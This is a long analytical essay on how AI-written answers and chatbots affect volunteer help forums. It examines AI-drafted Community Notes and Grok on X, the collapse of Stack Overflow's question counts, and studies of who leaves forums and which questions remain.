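Each of the Community Writer's notes also gets less scrutiny. They make up 41% of proposals but receive 22% of ratings, so on average each gets about 40% as many ratings as a note by anybody else. Miller and colleagues say this saves volunteers' time, and to a large extent it does. A program tracks the early ratings and withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings, so people don't waste effort on them. A note still needs about ten ratings before the public sees it.

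X is also testing a design in which people improve an AI's draft instead of writing a competing note. When someone flags a post, an AI drafts a "collaborative note" and contributors rate it, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), which studies the system in real use. Miller and colleagues excluded these notes from their June figures.

A rating system can't always stop a bad draft from spreading. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of it spread anyway and that Senator Ted Cruz posted a tweet based on it. A human could just as easily have written that note, but a program that proposes over a thousand notes a day gives people many more drafts to screenshot.

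### Grok's fast replies

Another AI on X often replies before the volunteers do. Anyone can tag Grok, X's AI assistant, under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers publicly. Volunteers who arrive later find an AI answer already in the thread, although this isn't AI-first placement in the strict sense because someone has to ask for it.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply. By early 2026 it typically took seconds, according to Wack and Warren. Community Notes is much slower. In the 2025 data, the median displayed note was written 21 hours after the post it corrected. Of the posts that got a displayed note, 86% had a Grok request first.

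Grok's speed didn't visibly discourage the volunteers. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were neither more nor less likely to get a displayed note, after controlling for factors such as the number of replies and reposts. They conclude that Grok complements Community Notes rather than replacing it.

This test is weaker than it sounds because every post in the study had at least one Grok request. The study compares posts with a few requests to posts with many, so it can't detect whether the first AI answer makes volunteers feel unneeded. Bobek and colleagues say they can't determine whether Grok affects how often or how soon people write corrections.

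A simpler possible reason why Grok didn't seem to discourage anyone is also that hardly anyone saw its replies. The median reply had 44 views, and most replies sat deep in a thread, where a volunteer looking at the original post would have no reason to go. An AI answer at the top of a Microsoft Q&A page is hard to miss, so the Grok result doesn't show that such answers are harmless.

Low visibility also makes errors less likely to be corrected. The median Grok reply got no likes, reposts or replies, so when Grok is wrong, usually nobody says so in public. It is hard to judge how often Grok is wrong. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts. Wack and Warren cite the same research but include a comparison that Bobek and colleagues leave out, which is that the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%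 of the time.

Volunteers don't cover everything that people ask Grok about. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of these, 84% had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Some of the posts didn't need one, since Grok judged about half of those on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, and true posts don't need correcting. When a post did have a note, the note came before the first Grok request 45% of the time. So people (and, by then, AI writers) were often working on a correction at about the same time as someone else was asking Grok.

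The two systems are now linked. X counts questions like "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note, and passes such posts to its AI writers. A question to Grok can therefore lead to a public correction that volunteers vote on, but another AI may well process the question before any person sees it.

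## Did AI chatbots cause the decline of help forums?

Studies of how ChatGPT affected forums measure the effect of people asking it privately instead of posting, not the effect of a forum showing an AI answer first. Most of them look at Stack Overflow, which effectively banned posts written by ChatGPT within a week of the chatbot's release, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note. Its volunteers were therefore not competing with an official AI reply at the top of the page.

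The size of the loss still matters for judging the effect of putting AI answers first, because a site that does so is probably also losing questions to private chatbots.

### From 207,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Stack Overflow received about 207,000 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month. By November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the monthly count had already fallen 47%, to about 109,000. It was about 1,300 in July 2026 and 969 in September, the lowest count in a table in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026), which also gives 808 questions for the first 24 days of October, or about 1,040 for the full month at that rate. By comparison, people asked 3,744 questions in August 2008, when the site was still in closed beta.

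The yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) show how the fall sped up:

| Year | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | – |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −14% over two years |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% over two years |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% over two years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

The site was shrinking before ChatGPT. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* uses monthly counts to date the sustained decline to March 2018, when there were 14.2% fewer questions than a year earlier. The pandemic interrupted the decline, with almost 183,000 questions in April 2020. The Pragmatic Engineer dates a faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. From 2020 to 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year.

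### Do deleted questions distort the counts?

Sources give at least four different totals for questions asked in July 2026. PPC Land found 1,442 in early August, Huxiu reported 1,304 a week later, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gives 1,346, and Cornelißen's table from late October has 1,175. All four exclude deleted questions, and moderators and askers keep deleting questions, so a month's total should shrink over time.

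But some totals have grown, which deletion can't explain. June 2026 went from 1,076 in PPC Land's figures to 1,705 in Cornelißen's, and December 2025 from 3,314 to 4,166. One possible reason is that the public database, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, was missing some posts. *All Questions*, a listing from Stack Exchange's own discussion site, includes a complaint that the Data Explorer left out posts from a new experiment with opinion-based questions. If the company later added them, the totals for those months would have risen. But July's total should also have risen, and it fell, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

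Even if the true figure for September were twice as high, it would still be 99% below the peak.

Deletions lower the older counts more because, as PPC Land points out, older questions have had more time to be deleted. The real fall from the peak is therefore probably even steeper than the counts suggest. Recent deletions have barely changed the peak count, however. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026) uses data that end in 2022 and gives 209,224 questions for March 2014, only 1% more than Cornelißen's count for the same month, made four years later.

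Neither figure includes questions that moderators removed soon after people posted them. *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) explains that the Data Explorer can count those too. According to jpluimers, a Sherwood News chart that includes them peaks during the Covid pandemic instead of in 2014. The same description puts ChatGPT's launch in 2024, so its other dates may also be unreliable. If the later peak is right, people were still trying to ask as many questions in 2020 as in 2014, but the site was keeping fewer of them. Some of the early decline would then reflect stricter moderation instead of a loss of interest, which would fit the complaints about closed questions. Demand would also have held up until much closer to ChatGPT's arrival than the usual chart suggests.

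Visits are harder to count than questions. When a chart showing a collapse in Stack Overflow's traffic circulated, the company replied that the chart came from outdated data. It had changed its cookie settings in May 2022, after which Google Analytics recorded the activity of fewer visitors, so a researcher who used the chart would have mistaken a privacy change for a loss of readers. The company acknowledged only "a small decline in traffic".

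### How to separate ChatGPT from everything else

Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but some of that drop would have happened anyway. To estimate how much, researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Stack Overflow's posts with the change at a similar site that ChatGPT should have affected less.

Suppose activity falls from 100 to 70 on the affected site and from 100 to 93 on the comparison site. The comparison suggests that the affected site would also have fallen to 93 without ChatGPT, so its actual level of 70 is about 25% lower (70 ÷ 93 ≈ 0.75).

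This result depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that the two sites would have changed by the same percentage if ChatGPT had never existed. Researchers can't check this directly, so they check whether the sites moved together before ChatGPT's release and assume that they would have continued to.

If the affected site's existing problems would have brought it down to 85 without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT's true effect was a loss of 18%, and the method overstates it by including some of the loss from those problems. The method can also understate the effect. If ChatGPT drew people away from the comparison site too, and that site would otherwise have ended at 97, the true loss was 28%.

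### What the early studies found

Like del Rio-Chanona and colleagues and Burtch and colleagues, two other teams compared activity before and after ChatGPT's launch. Xue, Wang and colleagues studied Stack Overflow in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Information Systems Research, 2026). In *Threatened by AI* (2023), Zhou, Cheng and colleagues compared Quora with China's Zhihu, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT.

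| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions and answers on Stack Overflow | Four other technical sites | 15% fewer on average, 25% fewer after six months |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions alone | The same four sites | 10% fewer on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Visits to Stack Overflow | A blend of other popular websites | About 12% fewer |
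| Burtch and colleagues | Questions on 50 common Stack Overflow topics | The same dates a year earlier | About 15% fewer |
| Burtch and colleagues | Posts in Reddit's programming communities | The same dates a year earlier | No decline |
| Xue and colleagues | Questions on Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | 14% fewer on average, 28% fewer by May 2023 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Questions on Quora | Zhihu | Fewer questions, but no fall in novel ones |

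(Slides by Burtch put the loss of visits at about 15%, or a million a day by the end of March 2023. The lower figure comes from the published paper.)

The study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues has the most convincing comparison group. Two of its four comparison sites were for university and research mathematics, at a time when the free version of ChatGPT scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school maths exams. Users of the other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, needed a workaround to reach ChatGPT.

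Three of the four sites belong to the same network as Stack Overflow. If programmers had left because they were fed up with the company, some of that anger would probably have shown on those sites too. The moderators' strike can't explain the result either, since it began in June 2023 and the data for the estimate end in May.

Before the launch, Stack Overflow and the comparison sites had followed similar trends. About eight weeks after the launch, a gap began to open between them, widening steadily until it levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. A gradual start makes sense if people were slowly taking up a new tool. The result also held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend, used data starting in 2019, or excluded the Russian and Chinese sites.

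They call the 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably took some questions from the comparison sites as well. That is true only if the parallel-trends assumption holds. The estimate is also imprecise. Given the standard error, the 15% average could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

Questions alone fell by less, 10%, and that drop was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. If questions fell by 10% and all posts by 15%, answers must have fallen by roughly 20%, since there were about as many answers as questions. Each question would then have received about 10% fewer answers than before.

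This is the kind of evidence that would support the displacement argument, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest lost recognition as the cause. But the margin of error on the question estimate is wide enough that the gap could be due to chance, and the remaining questions may have been harder to answer. Answers per question had also been falling for years. According to jpluimers' reading of the site's data, the average was above one until roughly 2018 and below one from 2020.

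For questions, Burtch and colleagues instead compared each topic's change around the launch date with its change around the same date a year earlier. Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing a site with its own past leaves long-running trends in the result. A steady decline should mostly cancel out because it would be present in both years, but a decline that was already accelerating would not, and Stack Overflow's had sped up after 2020. Burtch and colleagues also found that the losses were concentrated among newer users.

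Xue and colleagues compare parts of Stack Overflow with each other, which removes the effect of anything that changed the whole site equally. This would understate ChatGPT's effect if it also took questions from the parts used for comparison. An earlier conference version of the study estimated a fall of 2.6%, less than a fifth of the published figure. The choice of comparison can evidently change the estimate a great deal.

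Even so, three teams using different comparisons estimated average losses of 10% to 15% of questions. Their agreement is reassuring, but it would be more so if they had studied different sites. All three used the same Stack Overflow data, and a slump in hiring at American technology companies that winter, for example, could have affected every estimate except perhaps the one by Xue and colleagues.

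Some further evidence points to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared 69 programming languages and found larger declines in those with more projects on GitHub, where ChatGPT had more code to learn from (a correlation of −0.45). If an unfriendly culture were the cause, there is no obvious reason Python programmers would leave faster than users of an obscure language, although popular languages may have had more duplicate questions for moderators to close.

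They also used Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of about 89,000 developers. ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar non-users. That difference is tiny, but the company recruited respondents through its own sites, so anyone who had already left for ChatGPT was unlikely to answer.

The Quora result is harder to interpret because it relies on a comparison with Zhihu. China lifted most of its Covid restrictions a week after ChatGPT came out, and a huge wave of infections followed. Illness and worry may have led people on Zhihu to ask more questions or fewer, and either change would bias the comparison. The finding that novel questions didn't fall is more informative, because China's Covid wave doesn't readily explain why only ordinary questions on Quora would fall.

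### Reddit's advice communities kept their questions

If chatbots draw questions away from forums in general, Reddit should have lost questions too. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice, r/techsupport and r/learnpython, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants. They counted posts from December 2022 to May 2023 and from the same six months a year earlier, to cancel out seasonal swings.

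Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 14%, so the result is evidence against a large loss but not evidence that ChatGPT helped. An earlier study by Gao and Hahn found a fall of 8.3% in 17 Reddit advice communities by comparing them with their own previous year. Ibrahim and Zaki's result rules out a fall of that size in their sample.

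ChatGPT made no visible difference to six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, including r/explainlikeimfive, even though a chatbot can answer such questions well. These communities had 18% fewer posts after ChatGPT's launch relative to the hobby communities, but Ibrahim and Zaki found the same average fall across their 66 pretend launch dates. The communities had been shrinking at that rate for at least five years. Without the pretend dates, the highly significant drop after the real launch (p = 0.002) would have looked like people were asking ChatGPT instead.

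The advice communities did much better on the same test. The pretend launches produced an average effect of almost exactly zero, with individual results between −12% and +10%. Given that spread, a coincidental upward drift could have hidden a loss. If the advice communities had been drifting upward at the fastest rate found on any of the 66 dates, the true effect of ChatGPT would have been a loss of about 4%. The test therefore supports the claim that any loss was small, but not that it was zero.

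Some of the study's hobby communities exist largely to answer questions, which weakens its comparison with the advice communities. For example, people go to r/suggestmeabook to ask what to read next, a question a chatbot can easily answer. If such communities lost posts to ChatGPT, the comparison would understate the loss in the advice communities. The study also gives every community equal weight, so its results describe a typical community rather than the total number of questions on Reddit.

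The bigger limitation for measuring crowding out is that Ibrahim and Zaki counted posts but not the comments that answer them. People were still asking questions, but we can't tell from the study whether they were getting as many replies.

To look for evidence of who was replying, Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25. The share of posts written by AI rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That is too little to hide a fall of 8.3%, which would have taken about 5 points, though the margin of error includes 5 points under some of their assumptions. Comments showed no extra increase. However, the detectors could not reliably recognise comments written by two of the four AI models the researchers tried, so they could have missed some AI answers.

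The first six months may have been too early to see the full effect. Ibrahim and Zaki found that in 2024 and 2025, posts in the advice communities were up 24% relative to the hobby ones. They don't attribute this to ChatGPT, because Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews in the meantime, and either could have changed how many people found Reddit. Still, a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with a large hidden loss.

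Ibrahim and Zaki sometimes present their result as a challenge to the estimates for Stack Overflow. They write that no earlier study had used a comparison group less open to substitution over the same months. This is a little unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who chose their four sites for that reason. Ruling out a 25% loss on Reddit also doesn't rule one out on Stack Overflow, and Ibrahim and Zaki accept that the two sites may differ.

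Subject matter can't fully explain the difference, since Reddit's programming communities also held up. Burtch and colleagues attribute this to stronger social ties, while Ibrahim and Zaki point to Stack Overflow's strict posting rules, which could lead someone with a borderline question to try a chatbot first. Both explanations suggest that ChatGPT hurt forums most where asking a person was already unpleasant.

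### How much of the later collapse do the early estimates explain?

The early estimates stop in spring 2023, when Stack Overflow was still receiving tens of thousands of questions a month. Most commentary about the site's death concerns the period after that.

The site received 969 questions in September 2026, far fewer than a rough projection from the older causes and ChatGPT's early effect. Had questions kept falling at the 2020–2022 rate of 15% a year, the site would have received about 58,000 that month. That rate, if anything, overstates the effect of the older causes, because 2020 was an unusually busy year. Xue and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had reduced questions by 28% by May 2023. If that effect never grew, reducing the 58,000 by 28% still leaves about 42,000.

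| | Questions a month |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 109,000 |
| September 2026, if the old decline had continued | 58,000 |
| September 2026, with the early ChatGPT effect as well | 42,000 |
| September 2026, actual | 969 |

By this estimate, the decline that began before ChatGPT accounts for almost half of the questions lost since its launch, the early ChatGPT effect for about 15%, and something else for the remaining 38%. The first two alone would have left a busy forum with 42,000 questions a month. Something else removed 98% of those, and none of the early studies measured it.

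Chatbots got much better and many more programmers used them, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in questions. By 2025, 79% of developers in Stack Overflow's survey were using AI tools. At the old rate of decline, the site would have received about 71,000 questions a month in mid-2025. If every AI user had stopped asking and everyone else had carried on as before, about 15,000 a month would have remained. The actual monthly average for 2025 was about 9,000.

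So private substitution could account for most of the fall by 2025, but only if almost everyone who used AI stopped asking on Stack Overflow, and even then part of the fall would be unexplained. Perhaps the people who took up AI had been asking more than their share of the questions. The site may also have become less useful to everyone else as answerers left, which is the feedback loop that Burtch and colleagues described.

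AI answers at the top of search results are another possible cause. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer, told ITPro that he used to reach Stack Overflow through Google about ten times a day. Now he usually just reads Google's AI Overview, so he can skip the forum without opening a chatbot. Overviews can't have started the decline, because Stack Overflow had already lost most of its questions when they launched in the US in May 2024, but they may have added to it later.

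Some of the questions that forums lost also went to people elsewhere. When Schmalbach does click through to a website, it is usually GitHub Issues, where developers publicly discuss problems with the software they maintain.

Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns that the 2023 strike and the company's changing rules on AI content also interrupted the series, so AI can't explain all of the later fall. But the strike ended in August 2023, and the largest percentage fall came two years later. A single dispute doesn't usually do more harm each year, while chatbots that kept improving would, and so might the loss of the community's remaining experts.

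Extending the early comparisons between Stack Overflow and forums less exposed to AI can no longer settle whether chatbots caused the decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues deliberately stopped theirs because people in Russia and China soon had capable models of their own and chatbots became much better at mathematics. Once a comparison site also loses users to AI, the comparison understates the loss on Stack Overflow.

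Stack Overflow's question count is simple to measure, but it reflects moderation, deletions, rival forums and a decline that began years before the move to AI. That makes it a less clean measure of that move than PPC Land suggests in calling it "an unusually clean instrument". There is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT took a substantial share of questions in its first six months. AI very likely caused most of the collapse since then, given the speed and timing, but this conclusion rests on the lack of any other large enough cause, not on a controlled comparison.

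This makes the effect of AI-first placement hard to measure. Stack Overflow lost 73% of its questions between 2024 and 2025 without putting an AI answer at the top of every new thread. If another technical forum had introduced automatic AI replies at the start of 2025 and then lost half its human answers, the replies would seem to be the cause, even though private chatbots alone could have produced a loss that large.

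## Who leaves, and which questions remain?

A forum's ability to correct itself depends a great deal on who leaves, which a monthly question count doesn't show. Losing someone who asked one routine question a year and never read anyone else's has little effect, because that person did very little checking. Losing an expert who objects to weak answers and edits old ones has a much larger effect. Newcomers correct hardly anything at first, but they matter because some of them become the next experts.

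Askers and answerers overlap. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) identified 11,324 people who had used Stack Overflow mainly to ask questions. Nearly two-thirds of them had also answered at least one question in the year before ChatGPT's release, so a forum that loses habitual askers also loses some answers.

Most research on who left covers Stack Overflow and its sister sites, so it again mostly shows what happens when people can use chatbots elsewhere.

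### Are the experts leaving?

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland analysed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for a working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. Ching found that high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established contributors had tended to leave first, but their departures didn't speed up in the same way, so the gap between the groups steadily closed.

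This doesn't mean that experts were more likely to leave than anyone else. Suppose 2% of high-reputation users and 10% of other users leave in one month, and a year later 5% and 10% do. The experts' rate has more than doubled, but they are still only half as likely to leave. The university's announcement, which appears in The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community*, gives no rates, so the size of the loss is unclear. The timing is also unclear, because one passage puts the start of the acceleration in 2022 and another puts it after 2022. The difference matters because ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022.

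Kim and colleagues studied how much people answered rather than whether they left. They compared the activity of the 926,739 people who had posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release with the same people's activity in the following year. Most had posted fewer than ten times, too few to assign them a role. Of the rest, 20,650 were "producers", meaning that at least 80% of their posts were answers, and 11,324 were "consumers", meaning that at least 80% were questions.

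Producers wrote about 3.8 answers each per week at the start of the study. When ChatGPT came out, their average dropped about 0.2 below its previous trend and then declined faster than before. This probably understates the loss, because the average seems to leave out anyone who posted nothing that week. If so, a producer who quit would have disappeared from the average instead of lowering it. The figures for consumers suggest that inactive users were left out. Consumers averaged 1.64 questions a week, and if that covered all 11,324 of them, they would have asked nearly a million questions a year, which is hard to believe of about 1% of users.

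Neither result shows that AI was the reason. Answerers had fewer questions to choose from, and Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts may also have changed how people behaved. Kim and colleagues had no comparison site and describe their results as changes associated with the launch rather than effects of using AI.

### Did AI turn askers into answerers?

Consumers seemed to do the opposite of producers. After the release, they asked fewer questions but wrote more answers on average, and their answers became slightly more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that some of these people had always been willing to help but lacked the knowledge or confidence, and that AI removed the obstacle.

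That would be good news for forums, but a breakdown in the same paper makes it look doubtful:

| Consumers who answered | People | Average answers before | Average answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both years | 2,802 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Only before ChatGPT | 4,506 | 1.83 | – |
| Only after ChatGPT | 611 | – | 2.36 |

For every consumer who started answering, about seven stopped. If these averages are totals for each year, as they appear to be, consumers wrote about 16,000 answers in the first year and 9,100 in the second, a fall of 43%. The average per answering consumer still rose, from 2.2 to 2.7, because those who wrote least stopped. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these departures explain part of the rise. Some of the 4,506 would have stopped anyway, since the study picked people who had just had a busy year. But the site's former askers evidently didn't become a new source of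 answers.

There is better evidence that AI helps its users answer more questions. *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* (Shan and Qiu, 2025) used a difference-in-differences comparison on Stack Overflow and found that ChatGPT use was associated with more answers per day, and that these answers were shorter and easier to read. Shan and Qiu think people learned from the AI how to organise their answers.

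Intensive use of AI weakened the gain in the number of answers. Qiu told the Warrington College of Business that people who rely too heavily on AI must spend mental effort processing and refining its output, which can reduce participation. This is plausible, since AI can draft an answer in seconds but a volunteer still has to check each one.

Shan and Qiu measured the number, length and readability of people's answers, but not whether they were correct. Their result is also compatible with a steep fall in answers overall. For example, if a tenth of volunteers took up AI and each wrote 20% more answers, the total would rise by only 2%, far less than the decline in answers on Stack Overflow.

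### Can people still recognise an expert?

Ching attributes the experts' departure to "signal compression". A detailed, well-organised answer used to be a sign that its writer knew the subject and had made an effort. Now that anyone can produce one with a chatbot, it no longer distinguishes the expert. Ching argues that people who have invested most in their knowledge lose most from this, and that some decide answering isn't worth the effort.

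Shan and Qiu's result fits the first half of this argument, because more readable answers from AI users would make it harder to pick out experts by their prose. But Kim and colleagues found that askers came to favour experts more, whereas one would expect the reverse if expertise had become hard to recognise. When ChatGPT came out, the share of producers' answers that askers accepted rose by about 2 percentage points, while the share for consumers fell by 2 points and kept falling. In their checks, neither a move to harder questions nor more competing answers seemed to explain the consumers' decline.

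But askers can often run the code they get, so they don't have to judge an answer by how expert it looks. Other readers may vote on appearance alone. Kim and colleagues couldn't test this because their data included only vote totals, not how those totals changed over time.

Votes on South Korea's Knowledge iN support Ching better. Shin and Son found no clear difference between AI-written and human answers in upvotes, downvotes or how often askers selected them. People who posted AI-written answers were also more likely than others to hold one of the site's expert badges. A badge therefore doesn't guarantee that an expert wrote the answer, and badge-holders who still write all their answers without AI get no obvious reward for it.

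Even where expertise is harder to recognise, activity records can show that people stopped posting but not that they stopped because they felt undervalued. The experts may instead have had less to do, or have been angry about how the company treated its moderators. To test Ching's explanation, researchers would need to ask the people who left why they did, or compare topics where AI answers look convincing with topics where they obviously don't.

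AI-first placement would change this mechanism somewhat. An official AI answer is normally labeled, so readers are less likely to mistake it for an expert's work than they are with AI text that a user has pasted in. But even with a label, the expert has to write underneath an answer that may already look complete.

### Newcomers who don't come back

The best evidence on newcomers comes from Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, who posted *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation* in August 2026. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes the study in detail. The researchers followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. They grouped the sites by how easily an AI could produce the kind of knowledge each site covers and how easily a user could check it. They then measured the share of newcomers still active a year after arriving.

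| Sites | Before ChatGPT | After | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 5.5 | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 1.8 | 26% |

In Du and colleagues' reading, the more easily a site's knowledge can be turned into code or formulas, the more it lost. This holds in percentage points, but in relative terms Cooking and Travel lost slightly more than the science sites, and only the sites easiest to codify stand out. The evidence that newcomers leave where AI answers best therefore comes mainly from two sites.

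These two sites are also unusual because one is about AI and the other is about a closely related subject. ChatGPT's fame could have brought in curious people who asked one question and left, which would lower the retention rate even if nobody had switched to a chatbot. That explanation is less likely because the share of askers posting for the first time fell about as much on these two sites as on the others.

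Regulars, defined in the study as people with at least ten recorded interactions, behaved much as before. On the AI and data science sites, their retention fell from 57.7% to 54.1%. The drop was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that nothing changed. If each period had 300 regulars, for example, chance alone would often produce a difference of 4 points.

Even if regulars kept leaving at the same rate, losing newcomers would quickly shrink the group of regulars. Suppose 1,000 newcomers arrive each year, and everyone who lasts a year becomes a regular. At the old rates, 115 newcomers join the regulars each year and about 42% of the regulars leave, so the group settles at about 272 people. If newcomer retention falls to 6.0% and everything else stays the same, the group drops to 217 after one year and 167 after three, and eventually settles at 142. If only the regulars' retention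 had changed, the group would have settled at about 250.

This is a simplification, since many people who last a year never become regulars. But it shows why a forum can end up with half as many regulars even when each one is nearly as likely to stay as before. It also suggests that a forum that loses newcomers will have fewer regulars within a few years, because even regulars don't stay very long.

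In Du and colleagues' network of the Data Science site, the connected core shrank from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024. Activity on the AI and data science sites fell by about 80% from its 2020 peak, so some of the decline may well have come before ChatGPT. The remaining users also split into more separate clusters by topic. On Cooking and Travel, activity fell by about 40%, but the network kept its shape. A more divided network could make mistakes harder to correct, because someone from a neighbouring field may notice an error that all the regulars on a topic share.

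The median wait for a first answer grew by two to five hours in all three groups of sites, even though fewer questions should have made it easier for the remaining helpers to keep up. Either the number of helpers fell faster than the number of questions, or the remaining questions took longer to answer. The wait also grew on Cooking and Travel, where AI presumably had less effect, so the increase may have other causes.

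An automatic AI reply would end that wait, but newcomers might then have no contact with another person when they ask their first question. That contact draws many people into a forum. Du and colleagues' results can't show how much it matters, because people who ask a chatbot privately miss it too.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Burtch and colleagues found that the early losses on Stack Overflow were concentrated among newer users, while Ching reports that experts are leaving faster and Du and colleagues report that regulars are staying. Sanatizadeh, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement or entanglement?*, found fewer questions and answers from users with lower expertise on a leading question-and-answer site. The studies that follow established users measured quite different things:

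| Study | Who counts as established | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ching | Stack Overflow users with high reputation | How fast they left | Departures sped up |
| Kim and colleagues | Stack Overflow users with ten or more posts in a year, at least 80% of them answers | Answers per user | Fewer answers |
| Du and colleagues | Stack Exchange users with ten or more interactions | The share who stayed | Little change |

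Reputation accumulates over the life of an account, so a user may have earned most of theirs from a few popular answers ten years ago, as Lundblad might have done, and have been participating less and less since. Someone with ten interactions on the Data Science site may be an enthusiastic student. Correction depends on whether a person can spot a wrong answer and will do something about it, and neither reputation nor interaction count measures that directly.

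The studies also cover different periods. Kim and colleagues' data end in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, while Du and colleagues' run to 2025. If beginners switched to chatbots first and experts lost interest only after questions became scarce, early studies would show losses mainly among newcomers, and later ones would show losses among experts too. That sequence is plausible, but nobody seems to have followed the same groups on the same site long enough to confirm it.

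The results are compatible if newcomers were always the most likely to leave, experts' departure rate began to approach theirs, and many of those who stayed wrote less. That would be worse for correcting errors than any single result suggests. A count of active experts would not show that some still visit but no longer answer much, and stable retention among regulars can hide that hardly anyone is replacing those who leave.

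Sanatizadeh and colleagues say that losing contributions from less expert users makes communities more efficient. That may be true in the short run, because experts have fewer weak posts to read. But some of these users would have improved, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that a forum can run short of regulars within a few years if such users leave.

### Harder questions, or just fewer easy ones?

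Several teams have found that the questions people still ask are harder on average. Helic and Santos (2026), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, compared the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. The average question had been steady at about 39 lines and grew to 43.5 by May 2023. Answers grew from about 20.5 lines to 22. (Shan and Qiu found shorter answers, but among people who used AI. Everyone else may have been writing longer answers to longer questions.)

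Helic and Santos trained a model on programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode, which labels them easy, medium or hard, and then used it to rate the difficulty of Stack Overflow questions. By this measure, questions became harder because easy ones became less common and medium ones more common. Hard questions showed no clear trend, apart from a rise in hard Python questions that began in March 2023.

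The difficulty ratings are fairly rough. The model scored very well on LeetCode puzzles held back for testing, but the data contained each puzzle in four programming languages, so the model had probably been trained on some of the test puzzles in another language. A LeetCode puzzle is also not much like a question about a broken installation. Question length is easier to measure but harder to interpret, since people may write longer questions because a chatbot helped them or because they describe what the chatbot got wrong.

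Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed Stack Overflow for much longer, until November 2025. They used an AI model to classify 54,600 Python questions by difficulty, 30 from each day. Before ChatGPT's release, about a third were basic and over half were intermediate. Three years after the release, basic questions had fallen to 6.7%, while advanced ones had risen from 15% to 53.8%.

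People often disagree about which questions are advanced. When four trained annotators rated 324 questions, all four agreed on only 124. Han and colleagues checked the AI's ratings against those 124, so the check left out the questions that people found hardest to classify. Even so, a model that makes the same mistakes every year can still detect a trend, and this one is very large. A second measure, the complexity of the code in the questions, also rose, but by only 4.9% relative to its earlier trend across 13 languages.

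The number of advanced questions still seems to have fallen. Han and colleagues estimate that by the end of the period, the number of questions on 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend, so people asked about 20 questions for every 100 they would otherwise have asked. If 15 of those 100 would have been advanced, and 53.8% of the 20 were, the number of advanced questions fell from 15 to about 11.

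The raw counts for the whole site imply a much larger loss. Cornelißen's table gives 4,166 questions for December 2025, compared with about 109,000 in November 2022. Applying the Python percentages to those totals gives the following rough estimate:

| | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions | 36,500 | 280 | −99% |
| Advanced questions | 16,400 | 2,200 | −86% |

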